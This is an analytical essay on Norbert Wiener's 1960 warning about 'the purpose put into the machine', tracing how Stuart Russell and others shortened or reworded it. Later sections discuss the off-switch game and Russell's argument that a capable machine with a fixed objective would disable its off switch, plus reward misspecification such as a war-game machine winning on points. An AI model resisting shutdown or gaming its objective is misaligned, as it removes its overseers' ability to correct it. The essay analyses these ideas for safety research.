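# Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about "the purpose put into the machine" and its shortened versions

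## What Wiener wrote in 1960 and why

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919 and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In May 1960 he published a four-page article in the journal *Science* about the dangers of machines that learn. Near the end he warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop or correct in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often quote that sentence, usually leaving out parts of it.

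Wiener began working on control during the Second World War, when he and his colleague Julian Bigelow studied anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be, and people control both the gun and the aircraft. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recounts how the two men concluded that deliberate human movement depends on what engineers call feedback, in which the difference between the intended and actual motion is used as a new input to correct the motion. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person picking up a pencil, who sees and feels how far the hand still has to go and moves it to close the gap. Wiener took the name cybernetics from the Greek word for steersman. His 1960 warning is basically about feedback that comes too late.

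Wiener adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). His audience was the association's Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare. The AAAS's journal, *Science*, published the text on 6 May 1960 (pp. 1355–1358). The lecture made headlines, according to *The Original AI Doomer*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter essay that compares it with present-day warnings about AI. Automation was spreading fast at the time. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong (2004) counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years. He treats Wiener's article as the symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines.

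### The sentence and its parts

The warning is one long conditional sentence on page 1358. The table divides Wiener's words by the work they do.

| Wiener's words | Function |
|---|---|
| "If we use, to achieve our purposes, a mechanical agency" | The setting: people hand a task of their own to a machine |
| "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | The condition: the warning covers machines that people cannot stop or correct in time |
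| "because the action is so fast and irrevocable" | The reason: the action is quick and final |
| "that we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete" | The reason, continued: the information comes too late |
| "then we had better be quite sure" | The demand: certainty beforehand |
| "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" | The demand, continued: what people must be certain of |
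| "and not merely a colorful imitation of it" | The contrast: a purpose that only resembles the right one |

Wiener's warning here is conditional. He writes that people must be certain of a machine's purpose when they cannot interfere efficiently with its operation, and he gives a cause for that inability. Because he specifies "efficiently," a machine with a working switch can still meet the condition if nobody can use the switch to good effect in time.

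The reason Wiener gives combines two properties of the action: it is too fast for the information to arrive before it is over, and it is irrevocable, so information that arrives afterwards is no help. Hong applies both adjectives to the machines, which in his summary had become "so fast, smart, and irrevocable". That is a different claim, since an irrevocable machine would be one that nobody could get rid of. Wiener's narrower point is that a person may be free to scrap the machine and still be unable to undo what it did.

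He explains the contrast least. He never defines a "colorful imitation", so a reader has to work out the meaning from his examples.

### The belief that a machine is always open to interference

Wiener opens the article by attacking a view he attributes to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put into it. People often infer from this that a man-made machine must stay under human control, since people can interfere with its operation or change its policy at any time. On that ground they had dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replies that the machines of Butler's day had only power, while those of 1960 could also think and communicate to some degree. He then argues separately against the claims that machines cannot be original and that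 people can always interfere with them.

Against the claim about originality he cites checkers, and in particular the program that Arthur Samuel had written at the computer company IBM. The simplest game-playing program gives a fixed numerical weight to each of several features of a position, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. For each legal move it computes a total,

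score = (w₁ × command) + (w₂ × mobility) + (w₃ × pieces),

and it plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats such a program can use the same trick for ever. A learning program stops from time to time and goes through the record of past games to find the weights that best separate won games from lost ones. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book of 1964, gives the example of weights in the ratio 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The program then plays on with the new weights, and the old tricks may stop working.

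Wiener reports that a checkers program could play markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gives a shorter time, 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel had given the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features whose weights he did not know. Wiener concludes that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

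Samuel's defeats at checkers show only that a maker can fail to foresee what his machine will do. He could still switch off the computer, and according to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he was no expert at first and went back to beating the program after some instruction and practice. His defeats are still enough to refute the maxim that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, though Samuel defended it in a published reply to Wiener. The program revised its own weights, but the definition of a won game stayed as Samuel had written it. In checkers, that definition is the purpose put into the machine, and no amount of learning corrects it.

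Wiener supports the claim about interference with a separate argument about speed. He grants that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they can build. But they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its task, and he allows for a delay of years or even generations. The machine need not be more intelligent than its makers, only faster at the particular task. Wiener in fact expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time. People can still criticise what the machine did, but only after the criticism has stopped being useful. He gives the example of a driver who, even with working brakes, may hit a wall before he can take in what his senses tell him and stop the car.

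### Why the power to stop a machine is not enough

Later in the article, Wiener explains more exactly what goes wrong. Human action, he writes, is feedback action. We may fail to take a step that could well change the machine's course because we lack the information that would lead us even to consider it. This differs from the driver's problem, a delay of a second or so that quicker reflexes or an automatic brake might fix.

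Wiener draws the comparison from neurology. In the 1960 article he observes that locomotor ataxia can be as great a deprivation as paralysis. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with ataxia has healthy muscles and can move them. But disease has damaged the part of his spinal cord that receives sensation, so he can no longer sense his position through his muscles and tendons, and he cannot stand up. Wiener had described such a patient at length in *Cybernetics*. The man walks with his eyes fixed on his legs, throws each foot forward with a kick, and totters to the ground if blindfolded.

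Applied to machines, paralysis corresponds to a missing or broken off switch, and ataxia to a working switch whose operator does not know that it is time to use it. Wiener's reason, that "we have not the data", describes ataxia. He made the same point in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), in reply to people who had often assured him that learning machines add no new danger because their owners can turn them off at any moment. "But can we?" he asks. To turn a machine off effectively, a person has to know whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that knowledge.

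Better instruments can sometimes supply missing information, as in an example from *Cybernetics*. A railway signalman should not assume that the switches have followed his levers, since they may have frozen in place, so a telltale in the signal tower shows him the actual state of each switch and signal. This works because he can read the telltales about as quickly as anything changes on the line. But in 1960 Wiener was worried about a machine that processes incoming data faster than its operators can, and also about operators who could not interpret the readings at all. A machine that has revised its own strategy goes through many steps that its designer no longer effectively understands. This lack of understanding matters most while the machine is running and someone could still intervene.

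Wiener gives two causes for the missing data, the speed of the machine and the obscurity of its methods. His famous sentence mentions only speed, so it already left out part of his argument before anyone else shortened it.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener returns to the point in softer terms. He writes that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected. "The feedback goes through us", so we can turn back before it is too late. If designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, the chance of catastrophe rises greatly. He would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He also doubts the "failsafe" devices then in fashion, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because they are useful against dangers that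 engineers already understand but of very little value against those nobody has recognised. In the 1960 sentence Wiener made the inability to interfere a condition of his warning, whereas here he treats it as something that makes a badly chosen purpose more dangerous by degrees.

### The fables, the factory and the war game

Wiener tells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to make a point about time. A boy sets a broom to carry water while his master is out, and he is close to drowning when the master comes home. Wiener says that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for a charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before finding it, even though it was there.

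Wiener's next example is a bottle factory. Its owner has programmed it for maximum productivity, and the stock of bottles he cannot sell may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is not fast in the everyday sense, since he could have switched the factory off on any day of those six months, but he did not know that he should. The factory is therefore a case of ataxia, and it shows that "fast" in the sentence means fast compared with how quickly the relevant news arrives.

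In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son. The company admits no responsibility but offers £200 in consolation. The man wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses the last wish to send it away. Wiener treats the story as one of many tales in which magic grants wishes literally. (He also lists the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well, since that genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him and never misreads a wish.) The £200 is a good example of what Wiener called a "colorful imitation" of what someone wants. It is exactly the sum the father asked for, but he would not have accepted it had he known that his son would die.

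Wiener's most serious example comes earlier in the article. He thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine has to learn from a record, as the checkers program does, and no record of nuclear wars exists. Fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change so quickly that old experience would not apply. The programmers must therefore train it on a war game, in which somebody has to define winning. If that definition does not match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. The example fits both parts of Wiener's warning, because the action is fast and irreversible and the score resembles victory closely enough to mislead the people who wrote it.

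Just before the famous sentence, Wiener states a broader rule that does not depend on speed. He writes that trouble is to be expected wherever two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and that the results will be unsatisfactory if the communication between them about that purpose is incomplete. He then narrows the discussion to a machine that nobody can efficiently interfere with.

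Wiener made the broader point on other occasions too. In 1949, as Pessimists Archive recounts, he drafted an essay for *The New York Times* in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask. In February 1964, a few weeks before his death, he returned to the war game in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. "You'd better be sure that your criterion is what you really want", he told the magazine, and not a formalization of it. This version includes the demand and the contrast but leaves out the condition and the reason. The habit of stating the demand by itself therefore begins with Wiener, though here he perhaps saw no need to add that nobody can call off a nuclear war halfway.

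### Two time scales

The warning ends one section of the 1960 article. A few lines later, under the heading "Time Scales", Wiener looks back over his argument and emphasizes the reason for the warning. He writes that man and machine operate on two distinct time scales, that the machine is much faster, and that the two "do not gear together without serious difficulties". He calls this one of the chief causes of the danger of disaster in the use of learning machines.

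Wiener then extends the point to cases where the human is the faster partner. He writes that science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, and a scientist sees only a small stretch of the whole that his work serves. The scientist may believe that science contributes to the human ends he cares about, but he needs to keep checking that belief, and he can do so only in part. Wiener's last advice is to distrust the assumption that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

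## How the sentence has been shortened and reworded

Wiener's sentence has 72 words. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a 37-word version, and he has used a 20-word one on stage. Most of the shortened versions below are Russell's own or probably go back to him. They are not a systematic sample, so they show how people have changed the sentence but not how often.

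### Two wordings in June 2016

Russell was making the argument before he attached Wiener's name to it. His undated lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, describe the danger as AI that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than" what people want. They illustrate it with the sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas and the genie's three wishes. Wiener's article also has the apprentice, a genie and a story of three wishes, but the slides do not quote it. The slides probably date from about 2015, since Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on 1 June of that year that Russell had recently given a public lecture with the same title in Cambridge.

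A year later, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell repeats the line about AI becoming incredibly good at the wrong thing and adds a quotation from Wiener, the "legendary mathematician" who "put it this way". The quotation follows Wiener exactly as far as "cannot efficiently interfere". An ellipsis then replaces 27 words: the end of the condition ("once we have started it"), the whole of the reason, and "then". The demand follows, but without the contrast that completes it in the original. Russell doesn't mark this second cut with an ellipsis. He ends the quotation with a full stop after "desire", so a reader cannot tell that Wiener's sentence went on.

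In the same month, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues used the quotation to open a technical paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper sets up a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what the human values. In its version of the sentence, people use a mechanical agency "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", where Wiener wrote "efficiently interfere". The paper makes the same cuts as the magazine, but its wording differs.

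Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the sentence as one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful autonomous system "operates with an incorrect objective". They then give two examples of a badly stated objective, neither of which involves speed. The first is Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The second is a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers reward it for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

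Russell had Wiener's actual wording in print in the same month as the paper that changed it. It is unclear why the two versions differ. Scientific American advertises its fact-checking, so a checker there may have corrected the quotation against the original, while the paper kept the researchers' wording. This is a guess, but it would explain why the popular magazine quotes Wiener more accurately than the paper does.

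### How "interfere effectively" spread

The June 2016 paper is the earliest dated example of the reworded version. One of Russell's slide decks, *AI: The Story So Far*, is undated and could be as old or a little older. He prepared it for a colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The deck has "interfere effectively", the same ellipsis and the same ending. "King Midas, c540 BCE" appears under the quotation, as if he were its second author.

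Russell's January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, repeat both the wording and the joke about Midas. He then used the reworded version on page 10 of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on AI for general readers.

Others have since repeated the reworded sentence. Course slides from November 2024 at Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, credit it to "Norbert Wiener (1960)". Wikipedia's article "AI alignment", as it stood in December 2026, presents it as Wiener's description of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. The article cites two sources for the quotation. One is Wiener's 1960 article, which words the sentence differently, and the other is a work that Wikipedia also cites for Russell's own views.

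Scholars work out which manuscripts are related by looking for shared errors, and shared changes to Wiener's sentence can be used the same way. Two people who shorten a long sentence separately may well make the same cuts, but they are much less likely to also replace "efficiently interfere" with "interfere effectively". The course slides and the encyclopedia therefore almost certainly share a source with Russell's versions, though nobody can tell from the wording alone which of his texts each writer used, since it is the same in those texts.

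Some further evidence makes Russell the likely source for the course slides. The lecturer writes that everything we know is a direct consequence of intelligence, and Russell had put "Everything we have is the product of intelligence" on one of his slides in January 2017. The lecturer mentions Midas just before the quotation and, soon after it, the idea that an intelligent machine will act to preserve its own existence, which is also in Russell's slides. The content and order are closely similar, but the lecturer does not name Russell beside the quotation, so the copying remains an inference.

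### Where the rewording may have come from

The simplest explanation is that Russell or one of his co-authors copied the sentence loosely, or from memory. Wiener often uses "effective" in the article. He writes that the slowness of human action may nullify "our effective control of our machines", and that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. Someone who had read the whole piece could easily have remembered "effectively" instead of "efficiently" in a sentence about losing control. "Effectively" also sounds more natural to a modern reader, to whom "efficiently" suggests saving time or money.

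Russell's colloquium slides contain a similar slip in another passage from the same article. Near the end, Wiener writes that even a partial appraisal of what science does for human ends requires a forward glance at history that is "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable". The slides have "only partially achievable". As with "effectively", the replacement resembles a word Wiener uses elsewhere, here "partial" earlier in the same sentence.

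The subject of that passage also changed. In the colloquium slides it is "[this work]", in square brackets, which usually mark words added by the quoter. In the January 2017 slides Russell has "This work" without brackets, so the words look like Wiener's own. Wiener was writing about the individual scientist's place in the long history of science, but on the last slide of a talk about AI, "this work" would naturally mean research on making AI beneficial. The missing brackets also suggest that the 2017 slides are the later copy, which would place the undated colloquium slides in 2016 or earlier. This is a weak clue, because a speaker could also restore missing brackets in a later copy.

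Russell may instead have copied accurately from another text of Wiener's. Wiener gave the lecture in December 1959, more than four months before *Science* published the article, and *Time* magazine quoted him on 11 January 1960 under the headline "Revolt of the Machines". The Wikiquote page *Norbert Wiener* reproduces an extract from that report, which differs slightly from the published article: it has "the very slowness of our human activities" where *Science* has "actions", and criticism that comes "a time long after it is relevant" where *Science* has only "long after". Either Wiener revised his text before publication or *Time*'s editors changed the wording. If he revised it, there was an earlier text, which could have contained "interfere effectively".

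The extract does not include the famous sentence, so it cannot settle the matter. It joins the passage about human slowness directly to the one about the war game, which comes two pages later in *Science*. This early press quotation therefore keeps the substance of Wiener's reason but omits the explicit demand for certainty, whereas Russell's shortened versions keep the demand and omit the reason.

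A later reprint might also have altered the words. Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes (2022), in *Toward Ethical AIED*, the concluding chapter of a book on the ethics of AI in education, list the article under its *Science* page numbers, 1355 to 1358, but cite page 81 for Wiener's remark about the driver and the wall and page 88 for the warning. In *Science* those passages are on the first and last of four pages, so the quotations probably come from a reprint with smaller pages. That reprint gives no support to the reworded version, because their quotation of the warning has neither "efficiently" nor "effectively". Loose copying remains the better explanation unless somebody finds a text of Wiener's with "interfere effectively".

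### The demand by itself

In his 2017 TED talk, Russell dropped the condition. He read only from "We had better be quite sure" to "desire", 20 of Wiener's 72 words. He then remarked that King Midas could just as well have said it.

The slides show the same change. In January 2017, *Provably Beneficial AI* still quoted Wiener's sentence with its condition. Slides with the same title from two years later (Russell, 2019) omit the condition and begin the quotation with a capital "We" and no ellipsis, so the second half of Wiener's 1960 sentence looks like a complete one. The reference to Midas still appears below the quotation.

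The quotation did not get steadily shorter over time. The slides posted in February 2019 omit the condition, but *Human Compatible*, published that October, includes it. Russell seems to have chosen the length to suit the format, since an audience has only a few seconds to read a slide. Wiener had himself left out the condition in his 1964 magazine interview.

The loosest version is a remark of Russell's that the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, published with a clip from a seminar named "Possible Minds". Talking about filter bubbles on social media, Russell said that the purpose we put into the machine "has to be the purpose that we desire ...". The Foundation prints this as Russell's own words, so it is a paraphrase of Wiener and should not count as a misquotation. Anyone who knows the original will still recognise it. Russell kept the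 repeated "purpose", replaced "had better be quite sure" with "has to be", and added a disaster that Wiener's sentence leaves unstated.

### Versions that keep the reason

Some writers quote much more of the sentence. Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes omit only "efficiently", so in their version people "cannot interfere" with the machine once they have started it. They also change "colorful" to the British "colourful" and misspell Wiener's name as "Weiner" for most of the chapter. These look like slips, and only the missing adverb affects the meaning.

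They also use Wiener's reason, which the shorter versions leave out. They repeat his idea that machines become faster and more accurate while human abilities stay much the same, and quote his example of a driver who hits the wall before he can react. They apply this delay to people's own minds, arguing that recommendation systems on social media can push users towards more predictable and more extreme views, and that we may not realise in time how such systems are changing us. They credit Russell with returning to Wiener's observations, but did not take their quotation from any of his shortened versions, because those lack the words about speed and data.

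*The Virtuous Machine* (2018), a paper on machine ethics, quotes Wiener's sentence in full, along with the two sentences before it, which give his broader rule about incomplete communication. The paper introduces the passage as an early description of the value alignment problem, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce their short version. It does not discuss the part about speed.

An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, also quotes the whole sentence. Its author was struck by how much Wiener's article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk, and quoted several passages to show this, including the war game and the comparison with slavery. The post marks omissions between some of the passages, but none within the warning.

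The table shows which parts each version keeps. It marks the condition as "Kept" even if a version drops the words "once we have started it". Every version that cuts the reason also drops those words.

| Date | Version | Condition | Reason | Demand | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | Wiener, *Science* | Original | Original | Original | Original |
| June 2016 | Scientific American | Kept | Cut | Kept | Cut |
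| June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| Undated | Russell, colloquium slides | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| January 2017 | Russell, slides | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| 2017 | Russell, TED talk | Cut | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| 2018 | *The Virtuous Machine* | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| February 2019 | Russell, slides | Cut | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| October 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
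| Undated | Long Now Foundation, Russell's remark | Cut | Cut | Paraphrased | Cut |
| 2022 | Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes | Kept without "efficiently" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| November 2024 | Rose-Hulman, course slides | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| December 2026 | Wikipedia, "AI alignment" | Reworded | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| Undated | LessWrong post | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### The story about the checkers program

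Russell often tells a story about the warning's origin when he quotes it. In the TED talk he said that Wiener gave the warning shortly after he "watched one of the very early learning systems" learn to beat its creator at checkers. In *Human Compatible* he writes that Wiener had just seen Arthur Samuel's program do this.

Wiener knew about the program, but he does not write in the article that he saw it. He credits the checkers machines to IBM and does not mention Samuel by name. He relies on other people when he asserts that the machines show originality: "and so say those who have played with them". His figure for the training time is longer than the one Samuel published in 1959, which suggests that he got it from conversation or memory. He also repeats his friends' forecast that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and declines to make his own because he is no chess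 expert.

Wiener may still have been in the room. A spectator might rely on the players to judge whether a move was original, since they are better placed to do so, and he might misremember a number. Wiener would have needed to sit through hours of machine play to watch the program "learn", as Russell put it in the talk, but Russell may only have meant that Wiener saw the trained program win. The story is possible but unconfirmed without a letter, diary or witness to show that Wiener was there.

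It is also doubtful that the checkers program prompted the warning. Wiener had drafted a similar one in 1949, ten years before Samuel published his results. In the 1960 article, Wiener uses checkers in his argument about originality. The famous sentence comes two pages later, after the examples of the broom, the bottle factory and the monkey's paw.

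## What each cut does to the warning

Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. They can follow this advice in two ways, by keeping the ability to interfere or by making sure the purpose is right. When a speaker cuts the condition about interference, the advice becomes that people must always be sure of the purpose.

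### Without the condition

The bare demand to be sure of the purpose is stricter than Wiener's full sentence, which applies only to machines we cannot correct once they have started. Anyone who obeys the bare demand therefore also obeys the original. But it is less useful to people who are unsure of the purpose and have no prospect of becoming sure. The full sentence implies that they should not start a machine they will be unable to correct, while the bare demand implies only that they should try harder to be sure.

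Wiener's bottle factory shows how much the ability to interfere can be worth. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the factory makes 4,000 more bottles a day than its owner can sell. Then

unsold bottles = daily surplus × days before he stops it.

The owner has 4,000 unsold bottles if he notices after one day and 720,000 if he notices after 180 days, though the objective, maximum productivity, is equally wrong in both cases. If a better programmer cuts the surplus to 40 bottles a day but nobody checks the warehouse for 180 days, the owner ends up with 7,200 unsold bottles, more than the 4,000 he had when he caught the cruder objective after one day. Wiener's demand that the purpose be the right one concerns only the daily surplus. An owner who had heard only that half of the warning would work on his objective and might never think to count his stock.

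The calculation works because bottles pile up gradually. In a nuclear war, most of the loss may come with the first action. Noticing the problem quickly would then help very little, which leaves only Wiener's demand that we be sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one we want.

Wiener's broader rule about incomplete communication implies that a wrong purpose can do harm even in a machine people can stop. The owner who stops the machine after a day still has 4,000 bottles to get rid of. Interfering can prevent a disaster, but it doesn't necessarily get people what they wanted.

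### Without the reason

People may be unable to interfere with a machine because it has no switch, because it prevents them from reaching the switch, or because they find out too late that they should use it. Wiener meant the last. Most of the printed versions say that people cannot interfere but cut the reason, so readers have to supply their own, and those who have seen films about rogue robots may well imagine a machine that fights back. Wiener's sentence applies even to a machine that does nothing to protect its switch.

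The difference matters because the two dangers need different remedies. If the danger is a machine that resists being switched off, engineers should build one that does not, or put the switch out of its reach. Neither would help the factory owner, whose switch already works. He needs a weekly stock count, or a production line that stops when the warehouse is full.

Cutting the reason also widens the warning to any machine we cannot interfere with, including a slow one that has disabled its own off switch. Russell worries about that kind of machine, so the shortened quotation suits his argument better than the full one would, though he may simply have wanted something shorter.

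The same versions omit "once we have started it". This is a smaller loss, but those words mean that people should be sure of the purpose before they start the machine, when they still have all the time they need.

### Without the contrast

People usually catch a plainly wrong purpose before they start the machine. They miss a "colorful imitation" because it matches the real purpose in every case they think to check. For a factory owner, more bottles mean more money until sales stop keeping up with production, so a trial run in the first week would not have revealed the problem.

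An imitation can also delay the information. While the unsold stock grows, the productivity figures look excellent, and an owner who asked for maximum productivity is likely to watch those figures. The contrast therefore bears on Wiener's reason, since people may lack the data partly because they are measuring the imitation.

Russell's quotations keep "the purpose which we really desire", and "really" hints at the difference between the purpose we want and a "colorful imitation" of it. He usually adds the example of King Midas, whose wish for gold was an imitation of wealth, so his audience still gets the idea without Wiener's phrase. Readers who see the short quotation without Midas may take it as advice against obvious mistakes.

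### "Effectively" for "efficiently"

A modern reader may read Wiener's "efficiently" and the later "effectively" as different in meaning. An operator who could stop a machine only by blacking out a city could interfere effectively but not efficiently, so only Wiener's wording would cover his case.

Wiener probably intended no such distinction between "efficient" and "effective". Elsewhere in the article, he calls the human brain a "far more efficient control apparatus" than the machine in the higher areas of logic, and he credits this to the brain's capacity to modify itself rather than to accuracy and speed. By "efficient" he seems to have meant good at the job, which is close to "effective". He also writes that human understanding, "to be effective" in preventing disaster, should develop in step with the machine's performance. The substitution misquotes him but hardly changes his argument.

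Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes leave out the adverb altogether, which makes more difference. "Cannot interfere" on its own would exclude the bottle factory, since the owner could have interfered on any day. But they also quote Wiener's reason, so their readers can work out what kind of inability he meant.

### Whether the condition can go unsaid

The best case for leaving out the condition comes from Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people. Russell argues that a machine can't fetch coffee, or achieve any other objective, after somebody has switched it off, so a capable enough machine will take steps to prevent that, whatever its objective is.

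Some people had replied that an AI has no reason to resist unless its programmers give it an instinct for self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, sides with him. It traces the hope of a simple switch to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who spoke in a 1951 radio talk of "turning off the power at strategic moments". The paper suggests that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating the program AlphaGo at the board game Go.

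If that is right, C is true of every capable machine with a fixed objective. Anyone who accepts both C and "if C, then D" can conclude D, so a speaker with a few seconds on stage loses nothing by starting with D.

Russell's inference is valid, but it supports Wiener's demand for a different reason. Russell argues from the machine's incentives, which would be the same if it took a year over each move. Wiener's argument is about delay and would apply even to a machine with no representation of its own off switch, such as the car in his example, which hits the wall without first disabling its brakes. Someone could consistently accept either argument and reject the other.

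Russell's argument also depends heavily on the word "capable". To protect its switch, a machine must include the switch in its model of the world and be able to act on it. Samuel's checkers program could do neither, and a bottling line can't either. Such machines can have badly wrong objectives and still be open to correction, so the condition is false for them unless people learn of the error too late. Russell's argument therefore supports the bare demand only for capable machines, which may be the most dangerous kind.

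### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues treated interference as still possible. *The Off-Switch Game* examines what would keep a machine from disabling its off switch, and the answer involves giving up the fixed objective.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It aims to maximise that value but has only probabilities for what U is. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

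A person who knows U and never makes a mistake will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Writing E for the average weighted by probability, the robot compares

E[max(U, 0)] with max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. The left side is never smaller, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

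Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person. A robot certain that U = +10 would expect 10 either way and gain nothing. If it also saw even a slight chance of the person pressing the switch by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch. This is a numerical version of Russell's coffee argument, and the result follows from the robot's certainty about its objective.

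People do make mistakes. If the person takes the wrong decision with probability e, whether U is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4 the value of waiting has fallen to 2, and its advantage is gone. At e = 0.5 the person's choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same would not hold for an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning. Wiener had similarly separated the ability to move from the information needed to move well.

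Wiener's missing data is one source of such mistakes. An intelligent adult who cannot tell what the machine is doing may decide no better than the toddler. It is also an awkward source for the game, because the paper does not use a flat error rate. In its model the person allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Errors become rare when much is at stake. With β = 10, the person decides wrongly about 27% of the time when U is +10 or −10, but less than 1% of the time when it is +50 or −50. That is reasonable for carelessness, since people pay more attention to large decisions. Ignorance does not work like this. The factory owner could not have cared more about going bankrupt, and he still let the line run for six months.

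The game leaves out speed as well. The robot announces its action and loses nothing by waiting, so the action never outpaces the person. The researchers mention that the person's information about the robot's plans could be made uncertain, which is the case Wiener was writing about, but they leave this for future work. To explain why even a robot that knew the person's values exactly would need a switch, they suppose that the person knows some key fact the robot doesn't. Wiener feared the reverse, that a machine would take in data faster than its operators could follow.

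Even so, the game suggests a different response to Wiener's demand that people be quite sure of the purpose they put into the machine. Russell and his colleagues recommend making the machine unsure of its purpose, so that people can correct it if they gave it the wrong one. A robot with too much uncertainty is of little use, and they found that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. But their remedy is still to keep the machine open to interference, which is the route to safety that Russell leaves out when he quotes only the demand.

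### Samuel's replies

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a piece he called a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

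Samuel's reply to part of Wiener's article is fair. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who dominate their masters, and written that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. A reader could easily conclude that he thought machines would want to dominate. Samuel was in a good position to object because he had built one of the machines in question.

Samuel's objection that machines have no will does not answer the argument from speed, which doesn't depend on their having one. The bottle factory only carries out the intention its owner specified in advance, just as Samuel says, and it can still bankrupt him. Wiener was also worried about literal obedience, so the two men largely agree on this point. Samuel's account also allows for Russell's worry that a machine could keep its off switch out of reach. If a machine derives subsidiary intentions from the one it was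 given, this could be among them, even if no programmer intended it.

Samuel was harsher on Wiener two decades later. Commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an essay Wiener wrote in 1952, Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later papers, naming the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

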